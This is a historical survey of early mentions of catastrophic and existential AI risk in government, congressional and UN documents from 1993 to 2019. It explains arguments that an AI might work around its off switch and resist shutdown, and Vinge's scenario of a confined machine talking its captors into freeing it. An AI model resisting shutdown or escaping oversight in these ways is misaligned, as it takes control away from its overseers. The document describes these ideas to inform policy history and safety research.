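# First appearances of catastrophic and existential AI risk in official government documents

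## What counts as an official mention, and the ideas governments met

Governments and parliaments have discussed in official documents whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control or even end human life. A few of these documents are older, but most of the early ones date from 2014 onwards, and their conclusions differ widely. In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, in which the National Science and Technology Council judged that worries about super-intelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy". In 2021 British ministers told Parliament in the *National AI Strategy* that they took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously.

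Officials in both countries were using a vocabulary that they had borrowed from mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists.

### The borrowed ideas

Narrow AI works only in a specific domain. A chess program, for example, cannot translate a letter. General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is a hypothetical system that can do the full range of cognitive tasks at least as well as a person. The National Science and Technology Council defined it in nearly those words and called it "notional". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies AI risk, published excerpts from the council's report in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. One excerpt describes a milestone between narrow and general AI, a robot as capable as a person at all routine housecleaning. Vacuuming a flat floor is a narrow task, but deciding which papers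 on a desk are rubbish takes some knowledge of the person who sits there. French, German and Russian official texts often use "strong AI" for AI equal to human intelligence, and some authors also use the term to mean a conscious machine.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess engine that beats every grandmaster is superhuman only at chess. A superintelligence would outperform the best chemists, negotiators and AI engineers at their own work.

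The mathematician I. J. Good based an argument on that last ability in 1965. In the passage that later writers usually quote, reprinted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, he supposed a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design better machines, those could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The abstract of Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

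Good's argument assumes that machines get faster more quickly than improvements get harder. Suppose a machine takes one year to design a successor that works twice as fast. If the next doubling takes the same amount of work, the successor needs six months, the machine after it needs three, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never passes two years, so on paper unlimited improvement fits inside that time. Many writers call this runaway version the "singularity". But if each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, every generation takes a full year and the doublings never come any faster. Good's steps alone do not settle which case is nearer the truth.

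An intelligence explosion would matter less if the resulting machine did what people wanted. Value alignment means that an AI's goals match what people intend. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gives an example from a standard textbook of how this can fail. Someone asks a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it repeatedly dumps the dirt from its container onto the floor and cleans it up again. This follows the instruction but doesn't give the owner the clean floor they wanted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier described the same mistake on a larger scale in *Existential Risks* (2002). In his example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

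Russell, Dewey and Tegmark doubted that writing better instructions would solve the problem for a powerful system acting across many domains. They wrote that even a literal encoding of the law was far beyond the techniques of 2015, and that it would give poor results because lawmakers expect people to apply laws flexibly, case by case. They suggested research on systems that learn what people value, for instance by inferring preferences from behaviour.

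Loss of control means that people can no longer supervise, correct or stop an AI system. A badly instructed vacuum cleaner is only a nuisance because its owner can switch it off. The argument that loss of control could happen by default is that if a system selects whatever actions best complete its task, staying switched on helps with almost any task, because a system that is off completes nothing. Software with the sole goal of keeping a factory running might therefore work around the operator's off switch, as it would any other cause of downtime. Extra resources and information also help with most tasks. Researchers call a system "corrigible" if it does not resist shutdown or a change of purpose.

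This argument doesn't require a machine to be conscious or to hate anyone, which critics have often missed. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce, for example, said in a 2016 reply to a White House consultation (excerpted by MIRI) that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that machines can become sentient. That is a fair response to some films, but it doesn't address the off-switch problem. A better objection is that engineers may find corrigible designs before they build anything powerful enough to matter. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark themselves thought work on such designs looked tractable.

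Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover (endurable) or not (terminal). For one person, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal crash is terminal. For a country, the equivalents are a recession and a genocide. For humanity as a whole, the thinning of the ozone layer is endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, and would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". They include futures in which people survive but can never recover what they lost. A decade-long global tyranny would be horrible but not existential, because humanity could eventually recover.

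Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk* specifies "premature" extinction. Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the adjective is needed because physics guarantees that humanity will die out eventually, so extinction can count as an existential catastrophe only if it comes early. Catastrophic risk is a looser term for very large-scale harm, with or without extinction.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark argued that even a "non-negligible" chance of such an outcome justifies modest spending on AI safety research, just as people buy home insurance although they do not expect a fire. They added that confident dismissals have a poor record, since Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, called atomic power "moonshine" in 1933. They also quoted sceptics on a panel convened in 2008–09 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI),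 a scientific society for the field. The panel's members reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, though they too wanted more research on making complex systems predictable. The insurance argument supports funding research, but a government can accept it without agreeing that the danger should shape current policy on cars, jobs or privacy.

### How the subject reached officials

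Most of these ideas were more than ten years old by 2014, and Good's was nearly fifty, but different people were now talking about them. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. It argued that a superintelligence would be hard to control and might take over the world in pursuit of its goals. Brundage (2015) reviewed it for the journal *Futures* and judged it "markedly more up-to-date, clear, rigorous, and comprehensive" than earlier work on the subject.

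Celebrity warnings followed within months. On 24 October 2014 the entrepreneur Elon Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat". According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he also said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international, which made the matter one for governments. *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (Kedmey, 2014) reported the same appearance. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* covered an interview on 2 December in which the physicist, asked about the new software he used to communicate, said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge "for a decently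 long time".

Neither Musk nor Hawking was an AI researcher, but AI researchers did sign the open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released on 11 January 2015. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, reports that the first signatories included over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* printed the letter that winter.

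The letter is much milder than its reputation. Its text, on the page of the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), asks for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction. The attached document by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark discusses intelligence explosions in its section on long-term research. Because the letter itself left this out, people with very different views could sign it, including Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. An official could therefore cite the letter as evidence that the field wanted safety research, though it is poor evidence that the field expected a catastrophe.

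The publicity had reached Washington by 2016. The National Science and Technology Council noted that "recent pronouncements from some influential industry leaders" had drawn attention to the old science-fiction fear. In its reply to the White House consultation, excerpted by MIRI, the AAAI complained about Bostrom's book by name and about prominent people from outside the field who had amplified it, and said that most AI researchers were sceptical. It is unclear whether officials would have written about superintelligence without these warnings.

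### Weighing a text

A government document can contain a statement about superintelligence that no government has agreed to. The table is ordered from the weakest government backing to the strongest.

| Kind of text | Who stands behind the words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outside contribution that a government prints | The contributor alone | The replies to the 2016 White House consultation |
| Advisory report | Experts whom the government appointed | The UK AI Council's *AI Roadmap* of January 2021 |
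| Committee report | A committee of legislators | A report from a parliamentary inquiry |
| Resolution of a legislature | A majority of the whole chamber | The European Parliament's robotics resolution of 2017 |
| Adopted government policy | The government itself | The UK Government's strategy of 2021 |

The first row causes the most confusion. In 2016 the White House published the 161 replies it had received, including one from Bostrom's institute at Oxford that proposed research on algorithms that do not resist human interruption. If quoted without its author, that reply would look like a US government position on loss of control. Advisory reports can cause similar confusion, though to a lesser degree. British ministers followed the AI Council's main recommendation, to write a national AI strategy, but they remained free to ignore the other fifteen.

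The 2016 White House report is slightly hard to classify. A subcommittee drawn from many federal agencies wrote it, the council's Committee on Technology concurred, and the Executive Office of the President published it. It belongs in the last row, although its assessment of superintelligence is the committee's own and not a presidential order. The ranking also doesn't measure legal force, since a parliamentary resolution may not be binding and a national strategy is not a statute.

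Apart from their authority, texts differ in their attitude to the risk, and three attitudes, or framings, cover nearly everything in the early record. A text *dismisses* the risk if it calls the danger unreal or fictional. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, did this in his 2016 reply, writing that "fanciful doomsday scenarios belong in science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". A text *defers* the risk if it admits the possibility but gives it little weight in present policy, as the American committee did. A text *accepts* the risk if its authors say they take it seriously, as the British ministers did, or if they assign someone work on it.

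That last test needs care, because a deferral can also lead to work. The National Science and Technology Council set the fear of superintelligence aside and in the same paragraph recommended research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. If a text contains an explicit verdict, the verdict determines its class, and the task is recorded separately. If officials order work on the danger without giving a verdict, the order counts as acceptance. The task is often more informative than the verdict, because assigning a job to a named office commits somebody's time, while a minister can write "seriously" without committing anyone to act.

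### What "first" can mean

Any claim that a document was the first of its kind holds only for texts that someone has found and read. Many governments publish in languages that few researchers on this subject know, and some of those texts have no translation. Terms also differ, so an English search for "superintelligence" will miss a French report on *IA forte*. Unpublished drafts and internal briefings are a larger gap, since officials may have discussed the idea for years before publishing anything about it.

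Even dates on public pages can mislead. The Future of Life Institute's page for the open letter is dated 28 October 2015, but the letter was released more than nine months earlier, as Galef (2015) announced on the institute's site in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*.

The most common error is to confuse naming a risk with endorsing it. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council made an early official mention of human extinction by AI when it described a scenario that would leave humans "extinct at worst". It called the scenario a dystopian vision and recommended that such concerns should not drive public policy.

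## Early texts that governments printed without adopting, 1993–2014

In 1993, twenty-three years before the White House report, NASA printed a paper by a guest at one of its conferences that listed human extinction among the possible results of superhuman machines. An outside expert or a single staff member also wrote most other official texts on the subject before 2015, and a public body published them under its name. One clause in a 2003 US law is the exception.

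### A guest speaker at NASA

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge spoke in March 1993 at a symposium in Ohio that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored. The organisers wrote in the foreword to the printed proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), that they wanted to gather people interested in "speculative far-term concepts".

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He accepted Good's argument about machines that design better machines, but thought Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Vinge considered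 physical extinction possible but doubted that it was the most frightening outcome.

He also considered two ways of keeping such a machine safe and rejected both. The first was to confine it. He compared the machine to a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's planning would take about half a minute of the captors' time, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually give them "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free. The second was to build rules into the machine's mind. He expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable than unrestricted ones, so competition would favour the dangerous models. He applied the same reasoning to governments, arguing that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country which bans it only ensures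 that someone else gets it first.

Vinge acknowledged that the Singularity might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, the computers of 1993 could have been as much as ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain, and hardware progress might level off before any machine "woke up".

NASA printed Vinge's paper without adopting its views, just as it printed, in the same volume, a proposal to organise the eventual colonisation of the Milky Way. Vinge spoke only for himself when he accepted that the risk was real, and he recommended no action to officials.

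### A clause in an American law

Ten years later the idea reached Congress through a bill to fund nanotechnology. The inventor Ray Kurzweil testified at a House Science Committee hearing on 9 April 2003 (transcript: *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*). Brad Sherman, a Democrat from California, later recalled that the experts at the hearing expected a computer to exceed human intelligence in roughly 25 years.

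Sherman then amended the bill in committee to make clear that research on social and ethical concerns would include the possible development of "nonhuman intelligence", according to Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House*. In the House debate of 7 May (Congressional Record, 2003), the committee's senior Democrat, Ralph Hall, praised Sherman for helping to add annual reports on societal concerns. But he also said that some worries seemed "more in the realm of science fiction", and contrasted them with the "very real issues" of tiny particles and health. The House passed the bill that day by 405 votes to 19, as the American Institute of Physics reported, and the Senate passed its own version without a recorded vote in November.

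The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, which became US law on 3 December 2003, used more specific wording. It requires the national nanotechnology programme to ensure that researchers consider societal concerns, including the technology's possible use in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Agencies had to set up research on these concerns and hold public discussions, such as citizens' panels. Congress also ordered a one-time study from the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academy of Sciences, on whether nanotechnology needed standards or guidelines. The study's six topics included the use of nanotechnology in developing AI, self-replicating machines and encryption. The clause about AI beyond human capacity was still in the U.S. Code in 2018.

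This statute carries far more authority than anything else from the period, but its content is much weaker. Congress listed AI beyond human capacity as a "concern" without describing any harm, and a legislator could have voted for the clause while thinking of unemployment, inequality or human dignity. Under the scheme used here, ordering work on a subject counts as acceptance even without a verdict, but Congress accepted only a topic for study and did not say that such an AI might escape control.

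The text of Sherman's speech *Engineered Intelligence* (2007), which he updated in 2013, calls the creation of intelligence beyond the human level a more explosive issue than the spread of nuclear weapons. He compared humanity's prospects to those of the Neanderthals after our ancestors arrived. He was reassured mainly that an intelligent computer need not be "ambitious", meaning that it need not have a survival instinct and a desire to act on it. To illustrate, he said that his washing machine did not seem to care whether he turned it off, but his pet mouse did. He had therefore urged DARPA, the US military's research agency, to develop useful computers that avoided self-awareness, or at least ambition.

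This is less comforting given the off-switch argument, which does not depend on a survival instinct. Even so, Sherman, speaking for himself and not for Congress, was asking a government agency for something close to what researchers now call corrigibility.

### Two documents from 2007

In March 2007 a study that discusses the singularity, *Nanotechnology* (2007), appeared under the name of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, but one staff economist, Joseph Kennedy, signed it. Bergeson (2007) noted in *Joint Economic Committee of Congress Releases a New Study on Nanotechnology* that Jim Saxton, the committee's senior member from the minority party, had released it.

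Kennedy borrowed a timeline of four generations of nanotechnology from a federal science official and added a possible fifth, "The Singularity (2020 and beyond)". He reported, without endorsing the view, that some observers expected intelligent machines to make discoveries too complex for people. He also wrote, mistakenly, that every exponential curve eventually reaches a point of almost infinite growth. A quantity that doubles every year is finite at every date. Growth becomes infinite at a fixed date only if the doublings come faster and faster, as in the runaway version of Good's argument.

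The study comes closest to discussing the danger in a reply to Bill Joy, formerly a senior technologist at Sun Microsystems. Joy had warned in *Wired* in 2000 that AI might produce an intelligence superior to ours which, in Kennedy's words, "may not act solely in our interest". Kennedy accepted that Joy might well be right about where technology was heading, but doubted that the results would be so harmful. He argued that technology's benefits had so far vastly outweighed its dangers, and that societies had always found ways to manage even the worst of them. He also could not see how anyone could avoid this risk without giving up the benefits of automation.

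Kennedy deferred the question, conceding that such a machine might come but giving the danger no weight in policy. His appeal to history is reasonable for asbestos or railway accidents, where survivors can learn from the damage, but much less reassuring for a disaster that leaves no survivors. He also noted "relatively little serious debate among policymakers" about long-term existential threats, which is evidence of how little attention the subject received in Washington at the time.

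South Korea's Robot Ethics Charter is a more doubtful case. In 2007 the Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy announced that experts were drafting the charter because robots "are expected to develop strong intelligence in the near future" (quoted in BBC News 2007). The phrase resembles "strong AI", but the ministry was concerned with people abusing robots and robots harming people. A robotics official told Reuters that the government wanted to define the "technical and ethical limit" of robot development. The director of the ministry's robot division said that the charter reflected a determination to "secure the upper hand in the field of service robots" (Dawn, *S Korea on way to becoming full-fledged robot producer*). These statements describe a planned code of conduct for a growing industry and do not mention machines that surpass people or escape control, so the plan is not an early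 warning of catastrophe.

### The British evidence volume of 2014

In November 2014 the UK's Government Office for Science published a much fuller treatment. Sir Mark Walport, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, had chosen innovation and risk as the subject of his first annual report and had asked outside experts for evidence. Their chapters fill a separate volume, and Chapter 10 is Beckstead and Ord (2014), *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*. Nick Beckstead worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Toby Ord at the Oxford Martin School. Researchers from Oxford and Cambridge continued to supply British officials with material on the subject.

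They defined an existential risk, following Bostrom with small changes, as one that threatens humanity's premature extinction or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

Beckstead and Ord argued that people are now a greater danger to themselves than nature is. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1-in-500 chance of wiping them out in each century, the probability of surviving this long would be (1 − 1/500)^2,000, which is less than 2%. The true natural risk is therefore probably lower. They made the same calculation for *Homo erectus*, using 18,000 centuries and a 1-in-5,000 risk, and again gave the answer as less than 2%. The correct figure is about 2.7%, but the error doesn't affect the argument. Human technology has no comparable safety record. President John F. Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear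 war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

The chapter lists AI alongside engineered diseases and geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Its opening example is that rapid advances in AI "could give a single country a decisive strategic advantage". This danger comes from a government using a machine that obeys it, and would exist even if researchers had completely solved value alignment. The chapter later reports that many people feared catastrophic consequences for humanity from AI itself, while others were more sceptical. It does not explain how a machine might come to act against its makers, and does not include the examples of the vacuum cleaner or the off switch.

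Beckstead and Ord relied mainly on two attempts to find out what AI researchers believed. In 2012 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom wrote to the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and 29 replied. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Beckstead and Ord gave these results for the median respondent.

| Question | Answer |
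|---|---|
| 10% chance of such a machine by | 2024 |
| 50% chance by | 2050 |
| 90% chance by | 2070 |
| Effect on humanity extremely good | 20% |
| On balance good | 40% |
| More or less neutral | 19% |
| On balance bad | 13% |
| Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | 8% |

The authors warned against taking these numbers at face value. AI researchers are experts in building systems, not in forecasting their effects on society, and past predictions about AI have a mixed record. The percentages express personal confidence, not an objective chance. Also, 71 of the 100 had not replied, so those who did may not represent the field.

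Another reason for caution is that the five figures for the effect on humanity may be averages rather than medians. They add up to exactly 100, which separate medians seldom do. The difference matters because a few high estimates can raise the average of such a small group. The average would be 8% even if three respondents thought catastrophe 77% likely and the other 26 thought it impossible.

The second source was the AAAI panel, which brought together about 20 leading researchers in February 2009. One of its three groups examined radical long-term outcomes. The group's members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion and any large-scale loss of control. They suggested that the field should tell the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and the reasons for scientists' "overall comfort".

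Beckstead and Ord did not trust this verdict either. The panel had included no representatives of the people who were worried, and it had published no reasons for its confidence. They wrote that it had instead used language suggesting that such fears belonged to non-experts and science fiction. They also doubted that it had accurately reported opinion in the field, because the survey pointed to wider concern and Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, had begun to discuss AI publicly as a possible existential risk.

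They used the survey against the panel just after listing the survey's defects, which is a little awkward, and Beckstead was a colleague of one of the survey's authors. But their conclusion depends very little on either source. Some leading researchers saw a real chance of disaster and others did not, so nobody could rule the danger out. They therefore recommended deeper investigation and asked government to include long-term AI risks in its horizon scanning, the routine search for early signs of future threats and opportunities.

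They also answered the argument from history that Kennedy had made in Washington. They agreed that technology had so far done far more good than harm. But they argued that a society cannot learn to manage existential risks by trial and error, so government has to investigate them while the evidence is still speculative. They expected this to be politically difficult. Everyone benefits from a lower risk of extinction, so each country is tempted to leave the expense to others. The costs of regulation fall on a few industries that will notice them, while many of the people who would benefit are not yet born.

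### What reached Walport's own report

The opening pages of the Government Office for Science's *Innovation* (2014), the evidence volume, carry a notice that the views expressed "do not represent policy of any government or organisation". Walport repeated in his foreword that the chapters were the authors' personal views, but added that they had helped him develop his own conclusions.

Walport's own report, *Innovation* (Walport and Craig 2014), is a separate eleven-page document that gives chapter 10 one paragraph and never mentions AI. Walport and his co-author Claire Craig, who directed the Government Office for Science, told readers to be careful of "the 'Pandora's box' argument", the claim that a new technology may set off unforeseen events that threaten the human race. They credited Beckstead and Ord with describing a "very narrow class of risk", conceivable high-impact events about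 which there is little evidence. They agreed that in such cases "we must constantly scan the horizon", then observed that people had already opened Pandora's box when they discovered fire and learned to work metal.

The report thus kept the request for horizon scanning in general terms but left out AI, which had prompted it. Walport and Craig did name geoengineering as a clear example of a technology that needs international decisions, perhaps because spraying particles into the upper atmosphere is easier to picture than a machine that outperforms people at everything. Their paragraph defers existential risk as a whole, and it carries the authority of an adviser, not of ministers. The report's highlighted recommendations concern the National Risk Register (the government's public list of possible emergencies), research on risk, the design of regulation and scientific advice in Europe, and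 none of them assigns anyone to monitor AI.

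## The United Nations, 2015–2019

On 7 October 2015, Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, briefed delegates on AI at United Nations headquarters in New York. Bostrom presented the argument about existential risk that had appeared in the British evidence volume eleven months earlier.

Between 2015 and 2019, superintelligence came up in talks at the UN and in a few texts by its staff. The UN's members take a position as a group only when they adopt a text, such as a resolution. Guest speakers speak only for themselves, and the secretariat (the UN's own staff) and the UN's research institutes can write about a danger without any government's endorsement. A national leader at the General Assembly speaks for one country, as Boris Johnson did when he talked about AI there in 2019. States also discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva during these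 years, but those discussions concerned machines that choose whom to attack, which is a different danger.

### The briefing of October 2015

Georgia's mission to the UN organised the meeting with the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI). As a side event, it took place alongside a General Assembly session and adopted nothing on behalf of states. Its main subject was national plans against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers. Georgia hosted it because it had been the first country to adopt such a plan with UNICRI's support and wanted to share its experience. UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015) records 130 participants from more than 65 countries.

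AI came late in the programme. Tegmark began speaking nearly two hours into the video, and Bostrom began twenty minutes later, according to the timings in Tegmark (2015), *AI safety at the United Nations*.

The technology site Gizmodo published a detailed account of Bostrom's talk but misdated it to 14 October, the day Tegmark posted the video. UNICRI and Bostrom's own Future of Humanity Institute both gave the date as 7 October. Bostrom told the delegates that superintelligence was an existential risk, a term he defined almost exactly as Beckstead and Ord had in the British volume. He also repeated their claim that people now pose a greater danger to themselves than nature does. The Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015) quotes him as saying, "All the really big existential risks are in the anthropogenic category."

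He spent more time than Beckstead and Ord had on how a machine might escape its makers. He called this the "control problem" and described it as unsolved. He said the solutions that occur to people first tend to fail under close examination. (Vinge had rejected two of them, confinement and built-in rules, at the NASA conference in 1993.) The problem is harder because people need the control mechanisms before they build the machine.

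Bostrom then recommended creating a research field devoted to the control problem, able to attract leading mathematicians and computer scientists. He also wanted AI safety researchers to collaborate closely with AI developers, and every long-range AI project to adopt a "Common Good Principle", under which developers would build superintelligence for all of humanity and not only for individuals or companies. None of this required a treaty or a new UN body. Governments could have funded the research, but scientists and companies would have had to do most of the work, so even a delegate who was entirely convinced had little to ask their government to do.

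Tegmark's remarks are less well documented. Gizmodo quoted an article he had written the year before with Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and the physicist Frank Wilczek. They argued that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, while "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all".

UNICRI's written record describes a briefing on the "current and likely future capabilities" of AI and autonomous robots. It warns that such technology would appeal to terrorists, who might use autonomous systems to deliver chemical or nuclear materials. UNICRI's director, Cindy Smith, spoke of a duty to prevent "the deliberate misuse of new breakthroughs". The record doesn't mention Bostrom or Tegmark. It also omits superintelligence and the control problem, which the UN's own material covers only in the webcast.

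UNICRI's focus on crime explains the omission. A terrorist who flies a drone into a chemical plant is a criminal, but a superintelligence pursuing a badly specified goal could do far more damage without anyone intending harm, so there would be no criminal for the institute to investigate.

### A sentence from The Hague

Less than two months later, however, UNICRI put the idea in writing. On 30 November 2015 it held another briefing in The Hague, together with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and a Dutch network called the Hague Security Delta. The audience had come for the annual conference of Chemical Weapons Convention members. Most of the discussion was practical. Hamid Ali Rao, the OPCW's deputy director-general, suggested that autonomous machines could detect chemicals in places too dangerous for inspectors. Experts warned that criminals and terrorists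 could exploit the same advances.

In a sentence about the longer term, UNICRI's *Emerging Technologies and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2015) reports that the participants had recognised that progress towards "Artificial General Intelligence or Artificial Super-Intelligence" might bring "societal risks of an existential nature".

Here a UN institute named general AI, superintelligence and existential risk in one sentence, almost a year before the White House report. The sentence has little authority, however, because UNICRI was summarising a discussion held alongside a conference and did not specify who had recognised the risk. The countries at the conference agreed to nothing on the subject. UNICRI also placed the danger in the long term and proposed no work on it.

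### UNICRI's centre, from announcement to opening

UNICRI had started a programme on AI and robotics before Bostrom and Tegmark gave their talks in New York, so the talks cannot have prompted it. UNICRI's undated description, *Centre on Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, gives the start as early 2015, while the announcement in UNICRI (2017) gives it as 2014.

On 29 September 2016, during the next session of the General Assembly, Smith announced that UNICRI was opening the UN system's first centre on AI and robotics. UNICRI quoted her as saying that the centre's aim was "to enhance understanding of the risk-benefit duality" of the two technologies. The centre would collect knowledge, coordinate and raise awareness, so that officials could discuss risks and possible solutions "in an appropriate and balanced manner". UNICRI planned a risk assessment, training courses, expert meetings and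 workshops for policymakers.

The institute still discussed existential risk in its talks. On 28 November 2016, its senior adviser Irakli Beridze gave a presentation in The Hague that included a slide titled "An Existential Risk?". His slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics at the United Nations* (Beridze 2016), also list the session with Tegmark and Bostrom among the programme's activities. But the specific incidents under his heading "New Risks?" had already happened and involved drones. A drone carrying radioactive material had landed on the roof of the Japanese prime minister's office in April 2015, and French authorities had reported drones flying over nuclear sites at night.

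On 7 September 2017, Smith and the Dutch ambassador, Johan van der Werff, signed the agreement to host the centre in The Hague. UNICRI repeated the phrase about "risk-benefit duality" and added that the centre would monitor global developments, build an international network and contribute to policy. The Futures Centre's *UN opens new centre in Netherlands to monitor AI* said the UN centre would try to anticipate the threats of mass unemployment and of criminal organisations or rogue states using robots.

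UNICRI's undated description of the centre, written after the agreement, is narrower than Smith's announcement. The centre would now study AI "from the perspective of crime and security". The list of concerns omits superintelligence but includes physical harm from robots, autonomous use of force, biased or opaque algorithms, loss of privacy, criminal misuse, and job losses that might lead to migration and crime. UNICRI also complained that good practice for police use of AI remained a fringe issue, "confined to the realms of science fiction". Opponents of work on superintelligence often used the same phrase to dismiss that work.

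UNICRI formally launched the centre at the Peace Palace in The Hague on 10 July 2019. It said the centre's purpose was to understand AI from the perspective of "crime, justice and security", with the final aim of a future free of violence and crime (UNICRI, 2019). The Dutch foreign ministry, the city of The Hague and the company 1QBit funded the centre. A 1QBit representative had spoken at UNICRI's 2016 event in New York.

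None of these statements of purpose, from 2016 to 2019, refers to superintelligence. Smith's first version could include it, because "risk" is a broad word, but the later versions are much harder to read that way. The UN centre therefore opened with no stated task on the danger that Bostrom had described, although its parent institute had hosted him. Its staff may not have rejected his argument. They may have chosen problems that matched UNICRI's mandate and on which police forces and ministries wanted help.

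### Other UN bodies and the wording they used

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for information and communication technologies, held its first AI for Good summit in June 2017 with the XPRIZE Foundation, a non-profit that runs technology prizes. ITU (2018) called the series the leading UN platform for dialogue on AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the summit with a video message. According to the rough live captions in ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), he named cyber security, human rights, privacy and the labour market as concerns, and warned that developing countries could be left behind. He did not mention superintelligence or loss of control.

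Two other speakers at the opening came closer to the subject, but neither treated it as a danger. Houlin Zhao, who led ITU, said the chairman of Nokia had told him that people still had a chance against the machine at the board game Go a year earlier, but that now the top players could not win a single match, so "the machine looks like God". Zhao added that human imagination still seemed stronger. Marcus Shingles, the head of XPRIZE, showed a chart of how much computing power $1,000 had bought over the past hundred years. He said his own laptop was close to a mouse's brain in calculations per second, and he expected such a computer to match a human brain between 2023 and 2025.

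Vinge had predicted the end of the human era by extrapolating from computer hardware in a similar way, but Shingles concluded that individuals would soon have the tools to tackle hunger, disease and the UN's other development goals. Neither conclusion follows from the chart alone, because a computer as fast as a brain still needs software that makes it intelligent, and the chart doesn't show what such a machine would try to do.

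Zhao also told the audience that Guterres had proposed a special advisory committee on AI but then decided to wait for the summit. The panel Guterres eventually appointed, in July 2018, covered the wider subject of "digital cooperation".

His own technology strategy, the *UN Secretary-General's Strategy on New Technologies* (2018), followed that September. Guterres called it an "internal strategy", and it set out how UN staff would support the use of new technologies for development. His account of the risks covers inequality, unemployment, hate speech, terrorist recruitment, biased algorithms, illegal surveillance and cyber attacks, but not general AI. He also said leaders should prepare for changes such as the effect of automation on jobs and the ethics of "synthetic biology or geo-engineering". Beckstead and Ord had listed engineered diseases, geoengineering and AI as possible threats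 to human survival. Guterres's examples included the first two fields as ethical questions, with employment in place of AI.

One of his questions does touch on a danger from Beckstead and Ord's chapter, that AI might give one country a decisive advantage over the rest. He asked how to ensure that shifts in power based on new technologies "do not threaten international peace and security". But he was writing about new technologies as a group, and the question would apply equally well to cyber weapons.

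Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, chaired the twenty-member digital cooperation panel. The United Nations' *High-Level-Panel for Digital Cooperation Launches Report & Recommendations* described it as an "independent expert group", so its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence* (2019), is advisory. The members endorsed the report as a whole but did not agree on every recommendation. They recommended that people be able to explain the decisions of "autonomous intelligent systems", that humans be accountable for the use of such systems, and that auditors check AI against engineering and ethical standards. They also wrote that "life and death decisions should not be delegated to machines". Their summary, including its recommendations, does not mention general AI.

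Some of these measures would also help with a more powerful system. An engineer who can explain a machine's decisions is more likely to notice that it is pursuing the wrong goal, and an auditor could check whether an off switch works. Controllability means being able to stop the machine before it does harm. Accountability is less useful here because it identifies who must answer for harm afterwards, and an existential catastrophe might leave no court to hold anyone responsible.

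### UNESCO, from robots to general AI

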